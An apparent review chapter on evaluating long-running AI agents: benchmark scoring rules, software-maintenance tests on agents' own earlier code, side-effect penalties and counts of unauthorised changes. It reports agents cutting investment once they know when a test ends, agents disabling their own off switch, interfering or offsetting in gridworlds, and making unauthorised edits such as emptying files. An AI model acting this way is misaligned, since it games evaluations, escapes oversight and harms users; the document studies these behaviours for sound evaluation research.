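| Score | Formula | 50 tonnes every month | 50 a month, then all 100 in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total catch over 12 months | *C*₁ + … + *C*₁₂ | 600 | 650 |
| Discounted over 12 months, γ = 0.9 | *C*₁ + γ*C*₂ + … + γ¹¹*C*₁₂ | 359 | 374 |
| Long-run average | total catch / months, over an endless run | 50 | 0 |
| Terminal value, *p* = 1.5 | total catch + 1.5 × fish left | 675 | 650 |
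| Random end, *q* = 1/12 | *C*₁ + (1 − *q*)*C*₂ + … | 600 | 408 |
| Safe limit | months with at least 50 tonnes left after the catch | 12 | 11 |

### How FM-Bench scores a football club

Wang and colleagues designed the FM-Bench score so that an agent could neither neglect part of the 20 years nor make up for it with a sprint at the end. It combines a club's honours *H*, the value *V* that the manager has added, and the value *M* of its squad, with money in millions of credits:

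raw score = 18 ln(1 + *H*/60) + 10 ln(1 + *V*/40) + 6 ln(1 + *M*/80).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each further gain adds less to the score than the one before. If the club has lost value, the middle term becomes a penalty of the same form. A club with 1,100 honours points, 400 million of added value and a squad worth 200 million would score 53.3 + 24.0 + 7.5, or about 85.

Honours accumulate over all 20 seasons. Winning the league earns 100 points and any other finish in the top four earns 20. A first title adds 17.7 to the score of a club with no honours, a second adds 8.7, and a twentieth adds about 0.9.

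Added value is the club's average net worth over the last three seasons, adjusted for inflation, minus its net worth at the start. Because of the averaging, a windfall in the final season counts for only a third of its size. Inflation is 4% a year, so prices slightly more than double over the run, and a club whose net worth has only doubled has lost value.

Net worth counts players at 80% of their market value. Buying a player worth 10 million for 10 million therefore lowers net worth by 2 million, so an agent can't inflate this part of the score by buying players. Wang and colleagues rejected a version without this discount because buying players inflated the score again.

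The same rule makes selling players look profitable, which the squad term is meant to prevent. Suppose the club in the example sells players worth 100 million at a fair price just before the final count. Its net worth rises by 20 million, which adds 6.7 million to the three-year average and 0.15 to the score. But its average squad value falls by 33 million, which lowers the score by 0.76. Leaving inflation aside, the sale lowers the score by about 0.6 points, even before the weakened team plays a match.

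Cash above three times the annual wage bill counts at only 30%. A club with 500 million in the bank and an annual wage bill of 100 million gets credit for 360 million, so the agent has a reason to invest the excess.

The last safeguard lowers the scores of agents that fail early. If a run ends after *t* of the 20 years, the score is multiplied by 0.8 × (*t*/20)^1.5, which leaves 28% of it after 10 years and 74% after 19. The reduction applies only to positive scores, so an agent can't bring a negative score closer to zero by getting itself fired.

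These rules deal well with sudden sell-offs, but nothing after year 20 counts, and youth academies and better facilities take years to produce benefits. Wang and colleagues counted each model's investments in them per season and compared years 17 to 20 with years 2 to 16. Models that cut these investments more tended to score higher, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of −0.58 between the change and the final score. Fable 5 went from 2.4 investments a season to 0.8, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 1.4 to 0.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which finished 13th, went from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19.

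With 15 models, the correlation only just passes the usual significance test, and it uses each model's average over three seeds. On the individual seeds it was between −0.28 and −0.34. Wang and colleagues also examined several other behaviours and dropped some whose results were unstable, which makes one borderline result less surprising. A model that accounts for the approaching end may also plan better in general, so the cuts may not have caused the higher scores.

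Wang and colleagues call this behaviour "endgame awareness" and count it as a capability, which it is in a task that really ends. *SidConArena* (2026) tests agents in a bargaining game where good players build up production early and turn it into points late. Agents often do badly because they are too cautious to invest at the start. But a football club continues after its manager leaves, and the next manager inherits an academy that has had little investment for four years. If the correlation is real, FM-Bench partly rewards knowing when the test stops, which its designers tried to avoid. The damage is small compared with emptying a lake, since Fable 5's cut amounts to fewer than two actions a season. Telling the agents that the run would end sometime between years 15 and 25 would remove much of the incentive to cut back.

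### Who decides what good condition means

Wang and colleagues call the weights 18, 10 and 6 in FM-Bench calibration constants. They adjusted the weights until a random player, an idle one, a careful script and an all-knowing script finished in that order with clear gaps between them, then froze the formula before testing any model. This is a sensible way to make a test that separates good managers from bad ones, but it isn't based on a view of what a football club is for, so it can't determine how much money a title is worth.

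On one seed, Kimi K2.6 finished with 1,440 honours points and a net worth of 733 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 finished with 760 points and 1,313 million. The formula gives Kimi 88.5 and Opus 76.9. Supporters would probably also rank Kimi higher, but an owner who planned to sell the club might prefer Opus, which left it worth almost twice as much.

One option is to report several measures without combining them into one score. Zang records ten outcomes for each run of FromPitch2Board, including league points, cash, wages, squad value and the average age of the players. When GPT-5.6 took on selling and budgets, its league results fell and its squad was worth £6.6 million less. But the club ended with £5.8 million more cash, so a score based only on final cash would have risen.

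When there are several separate measures, an agent is the clear winner only if it does at least as well as every other agent on all of them, which is rare. A company selling an agent can also advertise whichever measure makes it look best. Zang still needs a ranking and bases it on league points, which gives the other nine outcomes no weight.

Evaluators may also choose measures that leave out people affected by the agent's decisions. Yan and colleagues compared each model with a scripted manager running the same company in the same market. GPT-5.6 Sol earned its company $132,000 more than the script did, but the seven rivals together earned $221,000 less. GPT-6 Astra earned its company $116,000 more, and its rivals together earned $350,000 more. A shareholder in the company would choose Sol by a small margin, while an official responsible for the whole industry would choose Astra. Neither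 calculation includes customers, so overcharging them would lower an agent's score only if they stopped buying.

Benchmark designers usually make these choices because nobody else has. For a real system, its owners and the people who depend on it should make them, and should do so before the runs begin, because anyone who sets the weights afterwards can choose the winner. They don't have to agree on everything. Biologists can set how many fish must stay in the lake, and the people who fish can decide whether they want the largest catch or a steady one. If the same agent comes first under every weighting that somebody seriously defends, the remaining disagreement doesn't affect which agent to choose.

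## Software maintenance: testing agents on their own earlier code

A software maintainer has to build on earlier patches, good or bad, but every SWE-bench problem starts from code that human developers wrote. In 2026, several research groups built tests in which agents keep working on code they produced earlier. Software suits such tests unusually well because copying a codebase takes almost no effort, so an evaluator can give one agent the same task on two different versions.

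### Technical debt and regression tests

Programmers call the problems that a hasty change causes later technical debt. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, define it as design or coding choices that favour speed now over quality later. Suppose a shop's website calculates sales tax in one place, and a programmer who needs the figure elsewhere copies the calculation. The copy works, but when the tax rate changes, someone has to find and update both copies. If they miss one, the shop will send out wrong bills.

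A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. To catch regressions, developers rerun the tests for earlier features after each change. These tests would catch a wrong bill, but they can't detect the duplicated calculation while both copies give the same result.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems that an agent can leave behind. Code debt is code that works but is awkward to build on. Inherited test failures are features that are already broken when the next task begins. Better design would reduce code debt, and more checking would reduce inherited test failures.

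### One task, two histories

To find out which burden matters more, Pan and colleagues released SWE-Maintain in October 2026. It contains 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories (archives of a project's code and its history). Each episode consists of three real changes by the project's developers, in their original order. The agent starts a fresh session for each change, so only the code carries over. Each time, it receives a short instruction but never sees the tests.

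The researchers run the second and third tasks twice. In the Developer-History run, the starting code contains the developers' versions of the earlier changes. In the Agent-History run, it contains the agent's own versions. The instruction, the agent and the hidden tests are the same in both runs.

If an agent fails the last of three tasks, one run is not enough to tell whether the task was hard or the agent had already damaged the code. With two runs, the task's difficulty affects both equally, so the difference between them reflects only the starting code and chance. Pan and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could matter, but the first task provides a check because both runs start it from identical code. The Agent-History runs did 1.8 percentage points better on that task, so luck is an unlikely explanation for their later losses. The researchers also applied the developers'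 three changes in sequence and confirmed that the earlier tests kept passing, except where a later change deliberately made a test obsolete.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had already made a similar comparison in July, using seven models and chains of related bugs. The models fixed 58.9% of bugs when the developers' earlier fixes were in place and 36.5% when the agent's own were. This drop is much larger than the one in SWE-Maintain, perhaps because Jin and colleagues chose bugs whose fixes overlap in the code. They also kept only chains that one model could mostly solve from the developers' fixes, which may have raised the 58.9% figure. Pan and colleagues went further and sorted the later tasks by whether the inherited code still passed its earlier tests.

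### What an agent's own history costs

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks after which the new task's tests and all earlier tests passed. The last column counts only the new task's tests.

| Later tasks | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's code | Difference, all tests (points) | Difference, new task only (points) |
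|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

When agents started from their own earlier code instead of the developers' code, their average success rate on the new task fell from about 46% to 40%, with a drop in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap widened from 4.0 percentage points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Even when they started from the developers' code, agents solved the new task but broke an earlier feature about 12% of the time.

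Two thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from themselves already failed earlier tests, and the agents almost never repaired them. The 1.9% figure partly reflects the scoring, because an inherited failure counts against the next task unless the agent fixes it without being asked. The drop of 7.6 points on the new task alone is better evidence of harm. Some of that drop comes from missing work, since in 28% of these cases the agent had produced no valid change. But where the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, success on the new task was still 4.4 points lower.

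When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The estimated difference was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), so any disadvantage in this group of tasks is probably small at most. However, these tasks were easier. Agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54% of them, compared with 24% in the group with inherited failures. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how well an agent's code holds up after a difficult change.

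### A mistake that the agent copied

One episode comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads patches. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from a string, which is text already in the computer's memory. The developer used StringIO, a standard Python tool that lets a program read a string as if it were a file. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cut the string into lines instead. The two methods look equivalent, but they treat the invisible character at the end of each line differently. With "old" and "new" on separate lines, and ↵ standing for that character, they give:

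- StringIO: "old↵", "new↵"
- splitting: "old", "new"

The agent's version failed the hidden tests because it had dropped the line endings, and nobody told the agent about the failure. The second task was to let another part of the library accept strings. Starting from the developers' code, the agent used StringIO and passed, so it was capable of the correct solution. But when it started from its own code, it copied the line-splitting it found there and failed.

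A second episode shows that code can pass its tests and still cause failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer recognises the name "xrange". The developer defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used the old name again, and 8 of the third task's 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The failure comes partly from adding code written for the developer's version, where the name was available, to the agent's version. A programmer working from the agent's version might have noticed that the name was missing.

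### Longer chains and larger changes

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models on 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from 140 Python projects. Agents completed about 95% of requests one at a time but only 51% of chains, where completing a chain meant passing every test at the end. This gap is less severe than it sounds, because twenty independent requests with a 95% chance each would all succeed only 36% of the time. Agents also sometimes repair a mistake before the chain ends.

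The paired runs are more informative. A request that follows an unnoticed mistake fails 9 to 19 points more often than the same request on the developers' code. When the agent code has passed its tests, models do about one point worse on average than on the developers' code. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding and extends it to much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three of the eleven models lost 3 to 4 points on tested agent code, so code debt may still affect some models.

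Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and allowing one repair. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The agents could not have supplied that warning themselves, because they were right only 53% of the time when asked whether finished code was correct.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger steps. Its 98 milestones are groups of related changes averaging 570 lines, from seven projects in five programming languages. Each milestone's score combines the share of required new tests the agent passes with a penalty for old tests it breaks. Scores were above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but the best agent reached only 38% when it had to build on its own earlier code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding features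 at a fairly steady rate while broken features accumulated. Agents building on their own code also kept their working context from earlier milestones, so the comparison isolates the effect of the code less cleanly than SWE-Maintain does.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, had agents develop a project towards the version its developers had reached, on average, 233 days later. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent carries them out. If the old version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, a version that passes 130 has covered 0.6 of the distance. The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of these values,

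EvoScore = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

where *a*₁ is the value after the first round, *N* (or *n*) is the number of rounds and γ is at least 1. This reverses ordinary discounting by giving later rounds more weight. An agent that scores 0.6 in each of three rounds beats one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 if γ is 1 (0.60 to 0.57), but loses if γ is 2 (0.60 to 0.71).

Most of the 20 models tested in SWE-CI avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. The programming agent isn't allowed to run tests, so agents in ordinary use would probably catch more of their own mistakes. SWE-CI also has no runs in which agents start from the developers' code, so its scores don't show whether an agent failed because of damage it did earlier or because the requirements were hard anyway.

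| Test | Steps in a chain | Models | Same task from developers' code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Maintain | 3 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes |
| ChainSWE | 3 to 5 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| BOBA-Bench | 20 | Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and 5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 | Yes, for selected requests |
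| SWE-Milestone | 9 to 23 | Claude Opus and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2, 5.2-Codex and 5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 | Yes, without the earlier context |
| SWE-CI | Up to 20 | 20 models from eight providers, including Claude Opus and GLM-5 | No |

### Whether working code carries debt

The results of one experiment conflict with the finding that tested agent code is as good a base as human code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. The researchers kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests, then gave the same agent a further task on both the rewritten and the original code. Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. The average loss was about 4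 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

The models were older (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5), which may explain part of the disagreement. The size of the changes may explain more, because the typical developer change in SWE-Maintain alters 17 lines, which leaves little room for poor design. Patel and colleagues found that the usual complexity measures did not predict where agent code caused trouble. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors, and the existing tests had evidently missed these differences.

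Agents' code tends to get messier as they extend it. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote programs from scratch and extended them over three to eight stages. Complexity became more concentrated in a few complicated functions in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. Telling three GPT models to avoid such code reduced this concentration by 34 to 58%, but on average they passed slightly fewer stages. Tidier code may take more than eight stages to improve results, or this measure may not capture what makes code hard to extend.

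Researchers who study technical debt in real projects mostly use static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues examined 302,600 changes that developers made using one of five AI assistants, such as GitHub Copilot or Claude. They found 484,366 problems, 89% of which were patterns that make code harder to maintain. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The study covered only AI-written changes, so it doesn't show whether people leave fewer problems behind.

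*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) is a registered report, a research plan published before the data are collected, so despite its title it has no results yet. The researchers plan to have GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 redo fixes that developers made before 2021. Each agent fix will start from the developers' code, and the researchers will add up the differences to estimate how technical debt grows. This method can compare many separate fixes, but it can't detect one bad fix leading to another, as happened in python_unidiff.

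### What passing tests leave out

Hiding the tests makes SWE-Maintain harder than most real maintenance, where developers usually keep tests in the repository and an agent can run them before it finishes. Pan and colleagues recommend this practice, which would probably remove part of the penalty they measured. Other features of SWE-Maintain may make it too easy. Half of its repositories have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, which is far less than the codebases in SWE-bench have, and three tasks are too few to show whether the gap would keep widening.

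The main result also relies on tests alone to measure quality, and tests can miss code that is slow, insecure or hard for people to understand. In all the paired experiments, another agent inherited the agent's code. A human maintainer might struggle with code that an agent extends easily, but Patel and colleagues left that comparison out because it would have required recruiting many developers.

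### Pairing histories outside software

The same design works on the lake. A manager who takes 51 tonnes a month has only 38 tonnes left at the start of the sixth month, and catches all 38. If the same manager instead takes over for the sixth month on a lake where a predecessor took 50 tonnes a month, the catch is 51 tonnes. The manager's own earlier fishing has therefore reduced that month's catch by 13 tonnes. In the first month both lakes are full, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

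Testing an agent on a company it managed earlier would take more preparation. The evaluator must be able to save the company's state and restart from it, which in practice requires a simulator. The reference history must come from a competent manager, perhaps a good scripted one, because a poor manager would make the agent's own record look harmless. An unmanaged company, the usual kind of comparison for side effects, would be a poor reference for the same reason. Both versions of the company then need the same later events, such as a rise in suppliers' prices, which the evaluator can arrange by using the same random seed.

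Cuadron and Gupta add that the agent's work must persist, later requests must depend on earlier ones, and the agent must not be able to see or rewrite the standard for success. For a company, that standard could include bills being paid, shelves being stocked and customers still receiving their orders. Checking these before each new task would show whether the agent was struggling with damage it had already done, as the earlier tests do for software.

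Memory is harder to equalise. An agent that has run a company for a year may have useful notes about its customers but would have none about those of the scripted manager's company. SWE-Maintain avoids this by starting every task in a fresh session, but an agent that manages a company normally relies on its notes. The evaluator could remove the notes from both runs or have the same program summarise each company's records. Either choice changes what the test measures, since keeping good notes is part of the job.

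## Measuring side effects, including effects on people

An agent that breaks a feature in its own code may have to work around the damage later, and the paired software tests count such inherited failures. But an agent can also cause side effects, changes that its task did not call for, that never affect its own later work. An agent managing a shop, for example, could delete a colleague's files, mislead a supplier or block a neighbour's doorway with boxes, and still finish the year with the highest bank balance.

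To measure them, an evaluator needs a state to compare the world with, called a baseline, and a way to express how far the world is from it, called a deviation measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that a poor choice of either can encourage harmful behaviour. They were training agents, so they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

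reward for the task − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline).

The number β sets how much side effects matter compared with the task. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a short detour, and a moderate β makes the detour worthwhile. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. An evaluator who isn't training an agent can use the same two components and report the distance alongside the task score.

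### Sushi, vases and three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. This is called interference, because the agent prevents a change unrelated to its task.

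The inaction baseline is the state the system would have reached had the agent done nothing. Measuring side effects against this baseline avoids penalizing the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the customer eating the sushi.

Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing creates another problem when the agent's job is to prevent something. In a second gridworld, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent does best by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

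The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, skipping an action leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still whole, so comparing only the present states would miss the harm. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what follows with and without the latest action, keeping the agent idle from then on, and compare the two futures.

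| Baseline | What the evaluator compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | The agent takes the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves the vase, then lets it break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Harm that idleness would also cause goes uncounted |

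Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the last row with an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash. Spilling coffee on the seats does no damage beyond what the crash would do, so the agent is not penalized for it.

### How far the world is from the baseline

One way to measure distance from the baseline state is by how difficult it is to return to it. This distance reaches its maximum as soon as returning becomes impossible, so it gives an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases no reason to spare the rest.

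Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state, not only the baseline. Let R(*x*; *y*) express how easily an agent in state *x* can get to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if the quickest route takes *N* steps, where γ is a discount factor. For an actual state *s* and a baseline *b*,

relative reachability penalty = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states *y* of max(R(*b*; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0).

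In words, the penalty is the average loss of access to possible states. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce it.

In the lake example, suppose the manager can catch only multiples of 10 tonnes, so that each month begins with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 tonnes of fish. The baseline is the unfished lake, which stays at 100, and γ is 0.9. If the stock has fallen to 20 tonnes, bringing it to 60 takes two months, compared with one month from a full lake. The loss for that state is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and it is the same for 80 tonnes. Refilling the lake takes three months, while the baseline is already at 100, so the loss is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. The other three states are no harder to reach than from a full lake, so the penalty, averaged over all six states, is 0.451 / 6, or about 0.075.

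| Fish in the lake (tonnes) | Months to refill without fishing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.075 |
| 0 | Never | 0.767 |

Attainable utility, a measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the states with a set of goals that somebody might have. If V*ᵣ*(*s*) is the most that an agent could achieve from state *s* if it pursued goal *r*, then

attainable utility penalty = (1 / number of goals) × sum over all goals *r* of |V*ᵣ*(*b*) − V*ᵣ*(*s*)|.

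For the lake, one goal could be the largest possible catch this month and another the largest possible stock next month. With 20 tonnes of fish in the lake, the best results are 20 tonnes for the first goal and 40 for the second. With a full lake, both are 100 tonnes. The differences are 80 and 60 tonnes, which average 70.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, so a manager who improved the lake would be penalised too. Counting only losses also has a risk. In a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, versions that used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses disabled it, while versions that penalised any difference did not.

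Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of penalty and baseline in their gridworlds with 20 seeds each. With the starting-state baseline, both penalties made the agent's behaviour worse. Agents trained with either one removed the sushi from the belt, while an agent with no penalty usually left it there. With the inaction baseline, the agent trained with discounted relative reachability put the vase back. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both penalties avoided the bad behaviour in all three main gridworlds.

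Neither calculation scales easily. The researchers gave the agent a perfect model of its world and estimated reachability between pairs of states, which is impractical for a company with thousands of customers. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, tried to avoid using a baseline. They trained a function to give higher values to states that tend to come later when an agent moves at random. Broken vases accumulate because they don't mend themselves, so a hundred broken vases score about a hundred times as high as one. The agent is then penalized for each increase. But the value may also rise if the customer eats the sushi while the agent walks past. The formula doesn't identify who caused the change, so the method could again give the agent a reason to interfere.

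### SafeLife and the cost of a poor penalty

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the first large benchmark for these ideas. Its world is a grid of living and dead cells that follow Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Changing one cell can therefore set off a long chain of changes. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red patterns, but nothing for the fragile green patterns nearby. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

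At the end of a level, the software runs a copy of the starting board for the same length of time without the agent. Two boards with random cells would never match exactly, so Wainwright and Eckersley sample 1,000 later states from each history and compare how often each type of cell occupies each place. They measure the difference with the earth mover's distance, so moving a cell one square adds little to the total, and creating a new one adds about as much as bringing it from far away.

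In the researchers' training runs, side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as agents stopped blundering about, but did not fall further as the agents became more skilled. The researchers then trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives the results for removing red patterns on boards with spawners, with disturbance shown as a fraction of the maximum possible.

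| Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Green patterns disturbed | Yellow patterns disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1. With a moderate penalty, the agents destroyed almost all the yellow cells, because each new one made the board less like its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. With the largest penalty, they did almost nothing.

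Wainwright and Eckersley warn against using the benchmark's own measure of side effects in training. An agent could learn to protect green cells because they are measured, and still be as careless as before about everything else. Similarly, if an agent running a simulated company knows that evaluators check how it treats suppliers, its good treatment of them is weak evidence of how it treats anyone else.

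### Why a manager is harder to judge

The gridworld agents were not responsible for the sushi bar, but a manager's job is to change the system, so the total change is a poor measure of side effects. A shop that has doubled its sales differs more from its starting state than a shop that has not changed, and it also differs more from an abandoned shop.

Doing nothing may also be one of the worst options. In the current version of Vending-Bench, an agent goes bankrupt if it misses the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, according to Andon Labs. An agent that never acts uses up its $500 after 250 days and fails about eleven days later. Measured against this baseline, an agent that ruins the business in about the same time has almost no effect, while one that keeps it healthy has a large effect. Wainwright and Eckersley similarly argue that, under a stepwise inaction baseline, an agent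 driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive option.

Small effects can also add up. The manager who catches 51 tonnes a month empties the lake in the sixth month. A measure that counts only permanent losses doesn't penalize the first five catches, because the lake would refill if the fishing stopped. It puts the whole penalty on the sixth catch, which at 38 tonnes is the smallest. Such a measure records the loss correctly, but too late for anyone to prevent it, and it doesn't show that the earlier catches caused it.

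An evaluator can partly address this by choosing a different comparison. Comparing the agent's run with one by a competent scripted manager shows which effects were avoidable, while comparing it with a run that nobody manages shows the total effect of managing the system. Yan and colleagues used the first comparison to measure each model's effect on its rivals' profits in CEO Arena. Listing effects by who bears them, such as rivals' profits, suppliers' unpaid bills and customers' refunds, also helps, because a single average distance would mix these with harmless changes such as a new shelf layout.

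### Rerunning the world without the agent

In a simulator, the evaluator can get the inaction baseline by rerunning the simulation from the same state with the same seed, but without the agent. Any differences between the two runs should then be caused by the agent.

Even with the same seed, runs with and without the agent can differ in ways unrelated to the agent's effects if every random event draws on one shared sequence of numbers. Suppose the sequence begins 0.31, 0.85, 0.12. Without the agent, the simulator uses 0.31 for Monday's weather and 0.85 for whether a customer walks in. With the agent, it uses 0.85 for how long a supplier takes to reply to the agent's email, so the customer gets 0.12 instead. Every later event also shifts by one place, so Friday's weather differs between the two runs and looks like an effect of the agent.

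Epidemiologists face this problem when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) notes that most such simulations use one central random number generator, and that the outcomes of paired runs quickly stop being correlated after the first difference. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) proposes computing each random number from the identity of the event it decides, such as "person *i* meets person *j* on day *t*". In an agent evaluation, the weather on day 12 would then be the same however many emails the agent had sent. The separate generators in CEO-Bench are a coarser version of the same idea.

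Some events still have no counterpart. If an advertisement brings in a customer who would otherwise never have heard of the shop, the history without the agent contains nobody to compare that customer with. Suppliers played by a language model may also answer differently on a second run, even with the same seed. A matched pair also shows only what the agent changed in one history. The agent might have driven a rival out of business only because a recession came in March, so the evaluator needs pairs from several seeds.

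### Unauthorised changes in office work

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly avoid baselines by listing what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, its designers listed the changes the user had authorised. Software extracts all the changes the agent made and removes the authorised ones and some routine bookkeeping. The paper calls the remaining changes collateral damage. If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it cancels the whole series, the loss of the other meetings is collateral damage, even though the requested meeting was cancelled.

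Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected somebody outside the organisation, for example through a stray email to a customer.

| Model | Runs that met the goal | Runs with unauthorised changes |
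|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were almost equally successful at the tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. A buyer who compared only task success would miss this difference.

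The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two emails fitted. The agent was supposed to ask for clarification on these tasks, so any change counted as unauthorised, and the software marked the goal as met whatever the agent did. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Human reviewers looked at 13 of the ambiguous cases and agreed in 10 that the agent should have asked, so some of these cases are debatable.

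Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when records depended on each other or when related records sat in different tools. A manager who has run a business for months works mostly with linked records, so the rate for isolated records probably understates how often such a manager would make unauthorised changes. In a smaller experiment, requiring agents to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models but also lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 points, a trade-off also seen in SafeLife.

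*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers coding agents that can change anything on a computer. It started with ordinary tasks and had one model make small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions until another model did the task correctly but caused some harm along the way. In one task, the agent has to write a program that appends the contents of one file to another, and running the program twice must not add them twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the file it copied from, which nobody had asked it to change. Each task has one hidden test for the work and another for the specific harm.

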